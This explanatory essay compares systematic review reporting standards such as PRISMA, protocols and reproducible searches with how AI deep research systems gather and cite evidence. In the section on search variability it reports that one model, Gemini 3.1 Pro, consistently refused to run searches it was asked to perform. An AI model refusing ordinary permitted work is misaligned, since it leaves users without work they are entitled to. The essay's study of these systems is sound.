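# Systematic review reporting standards as a model for AI systems that synthesise evidence

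## What is a systematic review, and why compare an AI answer with one?

A systematic review is a study that answers a set question by finding, selecting, appraising and combining all the eligible evidence, using methods that its authors state openly. Medical guidelines draw heavily on such reviews, and researchers have developed detailed standards for reporting them since the 1990s. AI systems now do similar work when they search the web, read sources and answer a question with citations. Both are forms of evidence synthesis, which means combining findings from several sources into one answer. In both cases, readers can check the cited sources but cannot see those that the author missed or left out.

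Suppose that ten trials have tested a herbal extract against the common cold. Four small trials, with 50 patients each, found that the extract shortened colds by a day. Six larger ones, with 300 patients each, found no difference. Someone asks an AI assistant whether the extract works. Its search finds only the four small trials, which had press coverage, so it answers yes and cites them. The reader follows all four links and finds every figure correct. Yet across all 2,000 patients, the average benefit is a tenth of a day, or 2.4 hours. Checking the citations more carefully would not reveal the problem, because the answer omits the six larger trials.

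The same problem has occurred with real medical evidence. *Improving the quality of reports of meta-analyses of randomised controlled trials* (Moher, Cook and colleagues, 1999) describes an example from chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The published trials showed a significant advantage for combinations of drugs over a single drug, but when analysts added registered but unpublished trials, the results no longer supported that finding. In a set of 39 meta-analyses (statistical poolings of the results of several studies), those limited to published trials overestimated the effect of treatment by 12% on average, compared with those that also included material from outside the usual journals. Leaving out trials published in languages other than English made a difference of only 2% on average. A reader who does not know what was left out cannot tell whether the omission matters.

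### The stages of a systematic review

In a narrative review, the looser and more familiar form, an author surveys a field and discusses the studies that seem to matter. Even if the review is learned and fair, the reader has to take the selection on trust. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), a chapter of the handbook of the review organisation Cochrane, names bias as the main problem with ad hoc searching and selection. A systematic review is meant to reduce this bias, chiefly by making decisions early. *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped* (McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues, 2024) says that reviewers should set the criteria for including and excluding studies in advance, and lists this among the features that distinguish a systematic review from a narrative one.

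A systematic review follows a fixed series of stages. The team first defines the question, which for a treatment usually means naming a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. It writes and dates a protocol, the plan for the review, before the search begins. It then searches databases, trial registers and other sources, and screens what it finds, first by title and abstract and then by full text. The team extracts data from the remaining studies and assesses each study's risk of bias, the likelihood that flaws in how the study was done have distorted its result. It combines the results, by meta-analysis where the data are suitable, and rates how certain the whole body of evidence is. At Cochrane, at least two people independently select studies, extract data and rate certainty, to catch each other's errors.

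*PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) reprints, as a model, the abstract of a review of psychological treatments for women who experience intimate partner violence. The reviewers searched ten databases, trial registries and other sources. They identified 8,122 records, judged 21 eligible and obtained data for 15 trials. Nearly everything the search found was therefore left out of the result, and readers depend on the reviewers' account of how that happened.

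Systematic reviews distinguish between studies, reports and records. A study is an investigation, such as a clinical trial with a defined group of participants. A report is a document that supplies information about a study, such as a journal article, preprint or conference abstract. A record is the title or abstract of a report as it appears in a database or on a website. Suppose researchers present a trial at a conference and later publish it in a journal. If two databases list the article and one also lists the conference abstract, a search of both databases yields three records of two reports of one study. The distinction also matters outside medicine. If an answer cites a preprint, a journal article and a conference abstract about the same study, it appears to rest on three independent sources, though all three describe the same group of participants.

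### From Cochrane to PRISMA 2020

In 1979 the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane criticised his profession for never having organised a critical, periodically updated summary of its randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the Cochrane handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), describes the work that followed from this criticism. Iain Chalmers and colleagues built a database of trials in pregnancy and childbirth and published a series of systematic reviews from it in 1989. The Cochrane Collaboration, now called Cochrane, began in 1993 after 77 people from nine countries met in Oxford, and it issued the first version of its handbook in May 1994. Its methods are slow, and a full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol.

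Over the same period, other researchers found that published reviews were poorly reported. Moher, Liberati and colleagues (2009), in *Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, cite a 1987 survey by Cynthia Mulrow of 50 review articles from four leading medical journals. None met all eight scientific criteria she applied. In the same year, Sacks and colleagues checked 83 meta-analyses for 23 characteristics and found that, on average, fewer than eight were adequately reported. A 1996 update found little improvement.

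In October of that year, thirty epidemiologists, clinicians, statisticians, editors and researchers met in Chicago to draw up a standard. They published it in 1999 as the QUOROM statement (Quality of Reporting of Meta-analyses), with a checklist and a diagram showing how trials were included in or excluded from the analysis. The group reported that it had found research evidence for only eight of the 18 checklist items. QUOROM covered only meta-analyses of randomised trials. A second group met in Ottawa in 2005 to revise it, and in 2009 published a 27-item successor, PRISMA, which covers systematic reviews with or without a meta-analysis.

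*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out the current version. By then more than 60,000 reports had cited the 2009 version, and almost 200 journals and review organisations had endorsed it. The revision still has 27 items, some with several parts, in seven sections.

| Section | Items | What the authors of a review report |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 1 | That the work is a systematic review |
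| Abstract | 1 | A summary that follows a separate 12-item checklist |
| Introduction | 2 | Why the review is needed, and its question |
| Methods | 11 | Eligibility criteria, sources, search strategies, selection, data collection, risk of bias, synthesis, certainty |
| Results | 7 | The outcome of search and selection, the included studies and their risk of bias, the combined results, certainty |
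| Discussion | 1 | Interpretation, limitations of the evidence and of the review itself, implications |
| Other information | 4 | Registration and protocol, funding, competing interests, availability of data and code |

Two of the changes from 2009 directly concern omission. Authors should now present the full search strategy for every database, where previously one was enough, and they should cite excluded studies that appear to meet the criteria and explain why they excluded them. The flow diagram, which shows the number of records at each stage from identification to inclusion, goes in the results section.

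### Conduct, reporting and appraisal

PRISMA 2020 is guidance on what the report of a systematic review should contain. Page and colleagues write in the statement that it is not meant to guide the conduct of a review and should not be used to assess how well a review was done, so a completed PRISMA checklist does not certify quality. Reviewers use separate guidance on conduct, of which the Cochrane handbook is the leading example. Readers who want to judge a finished review use an appraisal tool such as AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS.

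A systematic review can be reported well but conducted poorly. Suppose a team searches one database, lets one person choose the studies and pools good trials with bad ones. If it writes all of this down, it can satisfy the relevant items of the checklist and still produce a poor review. Another team might search thoroughly but not publish its queries, so readers cannot tell how thorough the search was. In practice, conduct and reporting are hard to separate. Moher and colleagues, in the 2009 statement, call them "closely intertwined", since a review that reports no assessment of risk of bias may well not have made one.

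Published reviews have often fallen short in both reporting and conduct. Page, Shamseer and colleagues (2016), in *Epidemiology and Reporting Characteristics of Systematic Reviews of Biomedical Research*, examined a random sample of 300 reviews indexed in the MEDLINE database in February 2014. At least a third did not report a protocol, a full search logic for even one database, or their source of funding. While 70% of the reviews assessed the risk of bias or quality of their studies, only 16% incorporated the assessment into the analysis. These figures predate PRISMA 2020, but Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis (2023), in *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, still describe many systematic reviews as flawed, biased, redundant or uninformative, and caution against applying the recommended tools superficially.

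A complete report helps the reader find weaknesses. Lasserson and colleagues note that systematic reviews feed into drug licensing and insurance coverage, so the process must be auditable and stand up to legal examination. In the case of the herbal extract, a note that the assistant had run one web search, opened the first few results and consulted no trial register would have given the reader a reason to doubt the answer, though it would not have corrected it.

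### Deep research systems and their raters

The AI products most like a review team are deep research systems, which run many searches, read sources and write a cited report. *SearchArt* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research, Kimi-Researcher and Gemini Deep Research as prominent examples, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) adds Perplexity and Elicit. *AI for Auto-Research* reports that these systems differ in speed, citation style and intended use but increasingly share one loop. They plan sub-queries, retrieve and read sources, update their working state, and repeat until they can write the report with enough confidence.

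*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) gives a minimal formal model of a system that can search, fetch and stop. A search returns a list of titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the content of one page. The fetched pages form an evidence pool $D$. The model writes its report from the question $q$ and this pool, $r = f_\theta(q, D)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. In systematic review terms, a title with its snippet is roughly a record, and a fetched page is often a report. The formula has no term for eligibility criteria fixed in advance, or for results that the system saw but did not open.

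The paper's definition of a good report has the same gap. Two of its three measures, factual grounding and consistency across sources, compare the report with $D$, the pool that the system itself collected. In the herbal extract example, $D$ holds four trials that agree, so the answer would do well on both. The third measure, completeness, compares the report with the question, which doesn't list the trials missing from $D$.

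The documents an agent reads are also not a neutral sample. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how early findings change an agent's later queries, which documents it chooses and when it stops. The researchers took questions from MS2, a benchmark built on systematic reviews, and estimated the direction of the evidence across all the candidate documents. Averaging the documents the agent had read gave a more accurate estimate when the average was corrected for the agent's chance of selecting each one. The correction reduced the error by 9.2%, and reduced the difference between estimates from opposing document orders by 39.4%. On runs of a public research agent, the reductions were 60.1% and 87.2%. These figures measure the benefit of the correction, not how many reports reach a wrong conclusion, but they do indicate that the order of search results can bias the evidence an agent reads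 even when every citation is accurate.

The visible part of an answer can also be flawed. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that the deep research systems of that year had citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. On debate questions, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode and 94.8% of Copilot's were one-sided. Later models may do better. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that, for half of the queries to a literature assistant, the finished report cited more references than the search had retrieved relevant publications.

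Much therefore depends on the people who check such output. A rater is a person who judges AI outputs, either to evaluate a system or to supply a signal for training it. A system trained on ratings learns to produce what raters approve of, and raters can mark down only the faults they can see. Rating guidelines can limit what raters check. Under those in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators decide whether a sentence in a report is faithful to the agent's own plan, its research notes and its list of verified sources, and every question they answer concerns that material. This is a sensible way to locate citation errors, which was the purpose, but an annotator who followed the same rules would pass the answer about the herbal extract.

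Readers can't see the sources a review leaves out, so reviewers agreed to describe their searches and explain their exclusions. Should AI systems that synthesise evidence do the same for users who expect an answer in minutes? If a system does describe its search and exclusions, usually in an account written by the model itself, could a rater check that account well enough to notice that six trials are missing?

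## What does a protocol written before the search prevent?

A protocol is the dated plan of a review. If the authors publish it before they search, anyone can compare it with the finished review and check whether the authors chose their rule for excluding studies before or after they saw the results. Without a protocol, even a reader who knows exactly which studies the review excluded can't tell.

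### What reviewers decide in advance

Lasserson and colleagues list the decisions a Cochrane protocol settles, which go well beyond the eligibility criteria. Review authors state which participants, treatments and comparisons they will consider, and plan a search with no limits on language or publication status. They choose the tool for judging risk of bias and the statistical method, including whether to report an effect as an odds ratio or a risk ratio. They name a small number of subgroups, with a reason for each, because a long list of unplanned subgroups is likely to produce spurious explanations. They also choose the outcomes for the main summary table, usually no more than seven, regardless of how large an effect they expect. Cochrane's *introducing word limit reviews and protocols* limits the background, objectives and methods to 6,000 words in total for protocols submitted after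 1 July 2026.

Peer reviewers can criticise the methods while the authors can still change them, because the protocol is published first. Cochrane publishes its protocols in its own database. According to Queen's University Library, those for reviews of treatments and diagnostic tests have also been added automatically to PROSPERO since October 2013. PROSPERO is a free public register of systematic reviews in health that opened in 2011. Each entry has a unique number and lists the main points of the plan, along with any later amendments and their dates. The University of York's *Number of systematic reviews registered in PROSPERO passes 300,000* (2025) reports 359 records at the end of the first year and 306,444 by December 2024.

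A PROSPERO registration is no substitute for peer review, and its date does not prove that a team set its criteria before the search. When the University of York redesigned the register in 2025, it announced that entries would appear automatically once their authors had approved them. A rule from October 2019 in PROSPERO's *Inclusion criteria* required authors to register before they began extracting data, so a team could have searched, screened and read hundreds of abstracts before registering its criteria.

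Under item 24 of PRISMA 2020, authors should give the registration number and say where readers can find the protocol, or state that they have none. AMSTAR 2 treats a missing protocol as a critical weakness. Authors should also report every amendment to the protocol, with the reason and the stage at which they made it. Cochrane authors do this in a section on differences between protocol and review.

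Even the example of a note on protocol changes that Page and colleagues reprint in their PRISMA 2020 explanation is incomplete. The reviewers explained why they lowered the minimum age from 12 to 10, but not why they made adverse events a primary outcome or demoted the rate of reinfection to a secondary one. They also did not say when they made any of the changes. Page and colleagues reported a change more fully in their own survey of 300 reviews, stating that one comparison was not in their protocol and that they had planned it after extracting the data but before analysing them.

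### How a late change can reverse a result

Suppose a team asks whether an exercise programme relieves chronic back pain, which patients rate from 0 to 10. The protocol allows only trials that followed patients for at least 12 weeks, because the team thinks brief relief matters little in a chronic condition. The search finds five trials.

| Trial | Patients | Follow-up | Pain score, exercise minus usual care |
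|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 6 weeks | −1.5 |
| B | 150 | 8 weeks | −1.2 |
| C | 150 | 8 weeks | −1.0 |
| D | 200 | 26 weeks | +0.4 |
| E | 300 | 52 weeks | +0.3 |

The team averages the differences $d_i$, weighting each trial by its number of patients $n_i$, so the pooled result is $\sum n_i d_i / \sum n_i$. Under the protocol only D and E count, and the result is $(80 + 90)/500 = +0.34$, meaning that patients who exercised ended up in slightly more pain. One member then suggests admitting trials with at least six weeks of follow-up, to use more of the evidence. All five trials now count, the result is $(-150 - 180 - 150 + 80 + 90)/900 = -0.34$, and exercise appears to relieve pain.

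Both rules are reasonable, and every figure in either version is accurate. A reader who sees only the six-week rule has no reason to object to it. A careful team would notice that the short and long trials disagree and report them separately, but nothing in the pooled figure forces it to. The choice of rule can be biased without anyone cheating, because people who believe in exercise will look hard at a rule only when they dislike its result. Stewart, Moher and Shekelle (2012) argue in *Why prospective registration of systematic reviews makes sense* that the pressures to be selective that affect trials are likely to affect reviews too.

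The number of possible reviews also grows quickly with each decision. A team that faces five either-or decisions, on follow-up, language, trial size and so on, has $2^5 = 32$ possible reviews to choose from. If it decides after seeing the data, it can pick the one whose result it prefers. A protocol commits the team to one of the 32 before it knows what result each would give.

### How often reviewers depart from their plans

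A protocol has this effect only if reviewers follow it or disclose when they do not. Kirkham, Altman and Williamson (2010), in *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process*, compared 288 new Cochrane reviews from 2006 and 2007 with their protocols. In 64 of them (22%) at least one outcome differed, and in 48 the change concerned a primary outcome, one of the few results that a review treats as its main answer. The researchers asked the lead author of each of those 48 reviews why, and 28 could recall a reason. Some had followed the advice of editors or peer reviewers, others had changed their minds before reading the trial results, and eight had made the change after reading them. Only four of the 64 reviews explained the change in print, and none of those eight did.

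If authors promote outcomes because the results look good, promoted outcomes should show significant benefits more often than unchanged ones. In this sample, 14 of 26 meta-analyses (54%) found a significant effect in favour of the treatment where authors had added or promoted a primary outcome, compared with 67 of 206 (33%) where the outcome had stayed the same. The ratio is 1.66 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.49), so the difference could be small or large. Demoted outcomes showed no clear pattern, but there were only 13 of them.

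Some protocols were too vague to constrain the reviewers. Of the 288, 84 did not distinguish primary from secondary outcomes, so the reviewers could emphasise whichever result they liked without departing from the plan.

Since 2008, Cochrane has required review authors to disclose differences from the protocol. *Discrepancies in Outcome Reporting Exist Between Protocols and Published Oral Health Cochrane Systematic Reviews* (Pandis, Fleming and colleagues, 2015) still found that authors had declared only 14.5% of the discrepancies in outcomes. In 2013, Cochrane's editors began checking new reviews for undeclared changes.

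Siebert, Caquelin and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the magnitude of changes from protocol to publication*, checked 97 Cochrane reviews published in 2018 and 97 other reviews with PROSPERO entries against their protocols for changes in population, intervention, comparison, outcomes and types of study.

| | Cochrane reviews | Other registered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with at least one such change | 53 of 97 (55%) | 65 of 97 (67%) |
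| Changes that the authors did not report | 46 of 108 (43%) | 114 of 119 (96%) |
| Major changes that the authors did not report | 10 of 35 (29%) | 44 of 46 (96%) |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the differences in the other two rows are far too large for that. Cochrane's requirements seem to have made authors more likely to disclose changes to their plans, but not much less likely to make them. However, the study is observational, and Cochrane teams differ from others in more than the rules they follow. The comparison group also includes only registered reviews, which were a small minority a few years earlier, when only 12 of the 255 non-Cochrane reviews in Page and colleagues' 2014 sample had a registration record.

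Other counts are lower. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation*, which covers reviews of a light therapy, reports departures from protocol in 29 of 129 registered reviews, with major ones in six. Most of the 29 made harmless changes, such as searching an extra database. Different counting methods probably explain part of the gap, since Siebert and colleagues recorded even a clearer definition of an outcome as a small change. Authors can also depart from a protocol by leaving out results they had planned to report. Page and colleagues cite studies in which 11% to 22% of reviews gave no result for at least one planned outcome.

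### A plan before an AI system's first query

A deep research system plans sub-queries that determine where it looks next. A protocol would also state which studies are eligible for inclusion, in a copy that the system could not later rewrite.

For the herbal extract in the earlier example, a four-line protocol would be enough. The system would commit to including every randomised trial of the extract against placebo, whatever its size, and to using the length of the cold as the main outcome. It would search a medical database and a trial register as well as the web, and average the results, weighted by number of patients. The surrounding software would store this plan with a timestamp before releasing the first query. It would then append any later change, along with the model's reason and a list of the pages the system had opened by then. Under PRISMA, human authors are expected to state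 the stage at which they amended their protocol. A retrieval log, the software's own record of queries, results and opened pages, would show this without relying on the model's account.

With such a plan, a user could see that the plan included a search of a trial register and that the log contained no query to one. But a system that had planned only a web search could have followed its plan exactly and still missed the six larger trials. A protocol does little about a poorly planned search, though it guards against criteria being changed to suit the results.

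A protocol can allow for changes, which many searchers would say they need because good searching is iterative. When the first results show that researchers use another name for the extract, the searcher tries again with that name, and a system that had to keep to its original queries would find less. A critic called *Preferred reporting items for systematic review and meta-analysis protocols (PRISMA-P) 2015*, a guideline on what review protocols should contain, too rigid about amendments. Its authors replied that they expected changes and asked only that reviewers document them. *COSMOS-E*, which gives guidance on reviews of observational studies into the causes of disease, allows reviewers to adapt a protocol to the number and type of studies they find, but not to the results of those studies.

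This answers most of the objection. New search terms change how a system finds studies, but not its criteria for including them. An AI system could therefore add queries freely, with the software logging each one, and file an amendment only when it changed its eligibility criteria, outcomes or method of combining results. The distinction that *COSMOS-E* draws is harder to maintain in practice, for people as well as machines, because abstracts and search snippets often state the findings, so a searcher who has learned what kinds of study exist has usually also read what some of them concluded.

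A protocol's date also proves less for a language model than for a team of people. The model's training data may have included the trials, or press reports about them, so a plan written before the first query may still be informed by the results. Human experts have the same problem to a lesser degree. Lasserson and colleagues accept that reviewers will often know some of the evidence already, so they recommend including methodologists from outside the field. Developers might approximate this safeguard by drawing the criteria from a fixed template for each type of question, or by asking the user to approve them.

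A protocol written before the search also doesn't prevent selective reporting if someone can repeat the synthesis without leaving a record. When a Cochrane team abandons a review, its protocol stays on the public record, so *Following 411 Cochrane Protocols to Completion* could trace 372 protocols from 2000 and 2001 and find that 71 had never led to a full review. Someone using an AI assistant can ask the same question ten times in an afternoon, under ten slightly different plans, and keep the answer they like best. Each answer would come with a properly dated plan, so only a record of all ten runs would reveal the selection.

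Speed also removes many of the innocent reasons for departing from a protocol. In the reviews that Siebert and colleagues studied, an average of 31 months passed between the protocol and the published review. In four of the reviews that Kirkham and colleagues examined, the primary outcome changed because new authors had taken over and judged its importance differently. Long delays and changes of authors can't justify altering the criteria halfway through a review that a system finishes in minutes.

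Someone still has to compare the plan with the answer. Siebert and colleagues suggest that journals assign this to one of the peer reviewers, or that software built on large language models check for undeclared changes. The second suggestion would suit an AI assistant well, since its plan, log and answer would already be together as text. A separate program could list the differences, and a rater could start from that list.

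## Can anyone repeat the search that a review reports?

Reviewers state in a protocol where they intend to search, then report in the finished review the search they actually ran, ideally in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. That person can then check the reported number of records, spot missing search terms, and update the review when new studies appear.

Most database searches use Boolean logic, which joins terms with AND, OR and NOT. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021), a guideline on reporting searches, reprints a three-line search for papers on professionalism and social media in Embase, a large biomedical database. A shortened version follows.

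| Line | Query | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `'social media'/exp OR (social NEAR/2 (media* OR network*)):ti OR twitter:ti` | Papers that indexers filed under "social media" or a narrower heading, or whose titles contain "Twitter", or "social" within two words of "media" or "network" |
| 2 | `'professionalism'/exp OR 'professional misconduct'/de OR unprofessional*:ab,ti` | Papers filed under either heading, or with a word beginning "unprofessional" in the title or abstract |
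| 3 | `#1 AND #2 AND [english]/lim NOT ('conference abstract':it OR 'conference paper':it)` | Papers on both lists, in English, except conference abstracts and conference papers |

The full version returned 692 records on 19 January 2017. The exact text shows details that a summary such as "we searched Embase for social media and professionalism" would omit. For instance, the searchers looked for "Twitter" only in titles, so they would miss a paper that mentions it only in the abstract, unless an indexer had filed that paper under social media.

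To rerun the search, a reader also needs to know the platform, which is the website or service the searchers used to access the database. MEDLINE is available through at least ten platforms, and each has its own codes. To restrict a word to abstracts and titles, Embase.com uses `:ab,ti` and PubMed uses `[tiab]`. A strategy pasted into the wrong platform may fail, or it may run but find different records. The date matters because databases grow, and MEDLINE added over 900,000 indexed records in its 2018 fiscal year alone. A reader who knows the date can restrict the search to records that were in the database by then, and check the result against the count of 692. If the repeat returns 7,000 records, either the published strategy contains an error or the database has changed a great deal.

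### Reporting a search and checking its quality

Guidance on reporting searches was inconsistent for years. In 2007, Sampson and colleagues compared eleven instruments for reporting searches and found only one item that all eleven shared. The PRISMA-S group later collected 405 possible items from 61 sources and cut them to 16 through three surveys of experts, a meeting and public comment.

| Part | Items | What reviewers report |
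|---|---|---|
| Sources and methods | 1–7 | Each database and its platform; databases searched together; study registries; websites and other material browsed; citation searching; people contacted; any other methods |
| Search strategies | 8–13 | The exact strategy for every source; limits, with reasons; published filters; strategies reused from earlier reviews; how the team updated the search; the date of the last search |
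| Peer review | 14 | Whether another searcher checked the strategy |
| Records | 15–16 | The number of records from each source; how the team removed duplicates |

Items 9 and 10 distinguish limits from filters. A limit is an option built into the database, such as "randomised trials only". It depends on indexers having labelled each paper, which can take six months or more, so a searcher who uses it can miss the newest trials. A filter is a tested combination of search terms that does the same job, usually with higher recall (the share of relevant studies that a search finds).

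Under PRISMA-S, reviewers should also report what they did in searches that nobody can repeat exactly. Google may personalise its results, so reviewers should say whether they tried to prevent this, such as by private browsing, and how many results they looked at. The algorithm behind PubMed's "related articles" feature is opaque, so they should name the feature and cite the papers they started from.

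A team can report all 16 items and still have run a poor search. To check the strategy itself, librarians use PRESS, a peer-review checklist that the Canadian agency CADTH first published in 2008. In *PRESS Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies* (McGowan, Sampson and colleagues, 2016), which explains the 2015 version, a second librarian checks six elements:

- how the searcher translated the research question into search concepts
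- Boolean and proximity operators, such as AND, OR and NEAR
- subject headings
- the words searched for in the text of records
- spelling, syntax and line numbers
- limits and filters

For the social media strategy, the second librarian might ask whether the search should cover abstracts as well as titles, and whether there is a good reason to limit it to English. The checklist reprinted in *What editors, reviewers, researchers and librarians need to know about the PRESS* includes the question of whether NOT is likely to remove something the team wants, which the librarian could fairly ask about conference papers. Karolinska Institutet's *PRESS 2015* lists a common fault called the orphan line, a search line that the searcher wrote but forgot to include in the final combination.

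Most of the experienced searchers whom McGowan and colleagues surveyed wanted the check done after the MEDLINE strategy was ready but before anyone translated it for other databases. The 2015 panel dropped a seventh element, the quality of those translations, because a librarian reviewing a single strategy may not yet be able to judge it.

### What happened when librarians reran 453 searches

*Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible* (Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues, 2024) tested how many published searches could be repeated. The team took a random sample of 100 systematic reviews that MEDLINE had indexed in November 2021, which contained 453 database searches. They checked each search for six PRISMA-S items that any database search needs, then tried to run it in the same database and on the same platform, restricted to records from before the original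 search date. They counted a search as reproduced if the number of results was within 10% of the original.

Reviewers reported all six items for only 22 of the 453 searches (4.9%). They named both the database and platform for 47.2% of searches, and gave a full strategy for 29.4%, an exact date for 22.7%, and complete information on limits for 22.1%.

| What happened | Searches |
|---|---|
| Too little information to try | 146 |
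| Excluded, or the team had no access to the database | 16 |
| Would not run | 17 |
| Ran only after an expert made choices or repairs, so the team did not compare counts | 142 |
| Ran, but the original count was missing | 44 |
| Ran, and differed from the original by more than 10% | 41 |
| Ran, and came within 10% of the original | 47 |

The 47 successes are 10.4% of all searches, and three of them matched exactly. Only one of the 100 reviews had every search come within 10%, and it was also the only review to pass the full test on both reporting and results. With a 50% margin, two reviews would have been fully reproducible.

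Of the 100 reviews, 99 had a PRISMA flow diagram, which begins with the number of records the searches returned. But 23 of the reviews gave no search strategy to show where that number came from.

Missing information caused most of the failures. Of the 142 searches that needed an expert, 100 needed the expert to decide which platform the reviewers had probably used. Nearly half of the 142 were generic strategies, each representing the searches of several databases, compared with four of the 47 searches that came within 10%.

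Mistakes in the published strategies also made searches hard to repeat. Of the 291 searches that the team could attempt, 56% contained at least one error, such as a code from another platform or a missing bracket. Suppose a reviewer means `(cold OR influenza) AND extract` but publishes `cold OR influenza AND extract`. A platform that processes AND before OR will return every record that mentions a cold, whether or not it mentions an extract. An error like this can turn 300 records into 30,000, and six of the reruns differed from the original number of records by more than 1,000%. Some differences were not the reviewers' fault. CINAHL, a nursing database, comes in several versions on the same platform, and each gives slightly different results.

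The 10.4% figure is low mostly because reviewers reported so little. Where the team had two counts to compare, 47 of 88 searches (53%) came within 10%. All but one of the reviews appeared in 2021, the year PRISMA-S came out, so few of the reviewers would have used it. The test was lenient in one respect, because Rethlefsen and colleagues compared the number of records and did not check whether they were the same records. A repeatable search can also be flawed. Of the 16 searches that met all six items and came within 10%, ten contained errors.

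An earlier study also found poor reporting. In *Reproducibility of Search Strategies Is Poor in Systematic Reviews*, Koffel and Rethlefsen (2016) examined 272 reviews from 2012 in leading journals of surgery, paediatrics and cardiology. They judged that 22% contained at least one reproducible search strategy and 13% contained one for every database. Paediatrics had the highest share with at least one, at 42%, compared with 11% in surgery. They judged only the published text and did not run the searches, so comparing the two studies can't show whether practice improved. *The case of the disappearing librarians* found a reproducible strategy in 78% of a later sample of 209 reviews, which researchers had gathered to study how authors credit librarians. All 209 had flow diagrams, but 9% had no search strategy.

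### Why an AI search can differ each time

Each record in a database either matches a Boolean query or doesn't, so the same query returns the same records if the database hasn't changed. Deep research systems usually search in ordinary language, and running their queries again could return different pages, even if the software logged every query word for word.

One reason is that many of their search tools rank by meaning. Such a tool turns the query and each document into lists of numbers, $q$ and $d$, and scores how closely they point in the same direction, for example with the cosine $q \cdot d / (\lVert q \rVert \lVert d \rVert)$. It returns the documents with the highest scores. Suppose a trial of the herbal extract from the earlier example ranks ninth, and the system reads the first ten results. A month later, three newly published news articles about the extract push the trial to twelfth,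 so the system never opens it. A Boolean search would have added the new articles to its results and still returned the trial.

The index behind the search also changes, and a web search engine cannot reliably show what it would have returned on an earlier date. The AI products change as well. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, could not tell which model their deep research tools were using on a given day. They found that Gemini 3.0 Pro searched capably when they asked it to prepare prompts, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, consistently refused to search. Personalisation may also make results differ between users. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports low consistency between the results different people got from AI tools, though how much of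 this came from personalisation is unclear.

The language model also introduces randomness, because it normally samples each word from a range of likely ones. A different word in one query can bring up different pages, which then influence the next query. If a second run had a 90% chance of repeating the first run's query at each of ten steps, it would match all ten only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

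Researchers have now measured the combined effect of these causes. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research system the same question about cybersecurity ten times and compared every pair of reports. They used the Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in both together:

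$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The median overlap between two reports' cited web addresses was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, and two reports of that length with two addresses in common would score $2/156 \approx 0.013$. The reports agreed more on the organisations, products and other named things they discussed, with a median overlap of 0.12. These results come from one system and one open-ended question, for which thousands of pages might be equally good sources. The measure also counts one article at two addresses as two sources. A narrow question about trials of a single drug would probably give more stable results.

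The researchers couldn't separate changes in what the system retrieved from changes in what it cited. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) gives some evidence on this point. It recorded every paper that a physics agent opened, and these also varied between runs.

Romanov and colleagues used a narrower question with a known list of sources. They asked seven deep research agents, five times each, to find primary research on how calcium binds to a heart protein, and compared the results with the 19 references behind a table in a 2006 review. Claude Opus 4.8 found the most on average, but a single run could find anywhere from seven to 14 of the references (37% to 74%). Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from one to seven. GPT-5.5 was much steadier, at around 39%, though a steady percentage doesn't prove that it found the same references each time.

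### Rerunning a search and replaying it

A search that can't be rerun with the same result can still be replayed from a saved record of what the search tool first returned. For a Boolean search, reporting the strategy is usually enough, though Rethlefsen and colleagues suggest in PRISMA-S that reviewers may also deposit a file of all the records they retrieved. The saved record matters much more for an AI search, because nobody can recreate the results later.

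*Search Shapes Conclusions*, the study of how early results steer an agent, shows how thorough such a record can be. At every search round, the researchers logged the probability that the agent would select each candidate document. They also stored the agent's state and the random numbers it used, so they could restart a run from the same point and change one thing at a time. An everyday assistant wouldn't need all of this, but a retrieval log that also kept the date, the order of the results and the text of the opened pages would let a reader follow what happened. Copyright may restrict who can see the stored text, a problem reviewers already face because they have to remove abstracts from their record files before sharing them publicly.

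A reader who replayed a saved record of the herbal extract search could find out whether the six larger trials were absent from the results or were listed at number 14 and never opened, but not whether another search would have found a seventh. Rerunning the search several times gives some idea of that. If each run finds new trials, one run was not enough. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that combining the papers from several deep research runs roughly doubled the coverage of the literature.

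### How much of the evidence AI searches find

Several studies have compared the papers that AI systems find with those found by people. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, used the paid version of Elicit, a research assistant, to search for studies on the questions from four completed evidence syntheses. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* had ChatGPT repeat a PubMed search on dental implants. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested whether seven deep research agents could find the papers that experts cite in surveys of a field.

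| Study | System | Compared with | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and Golder | Elicit Pro | Studies included in four evidence syntheses | 39.5% on average, from 25.5% to 69.2% |
| *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* | ChatGPT deep research | 23 articles that reviewers selected by hand | 47.8% |
| Romanov and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, the best of seven | 19 references behind a table in one review | 53.7% on average |
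| *TaxoBench* | o3, the best of seven | Papers cited in expert surveys | 20.9% |

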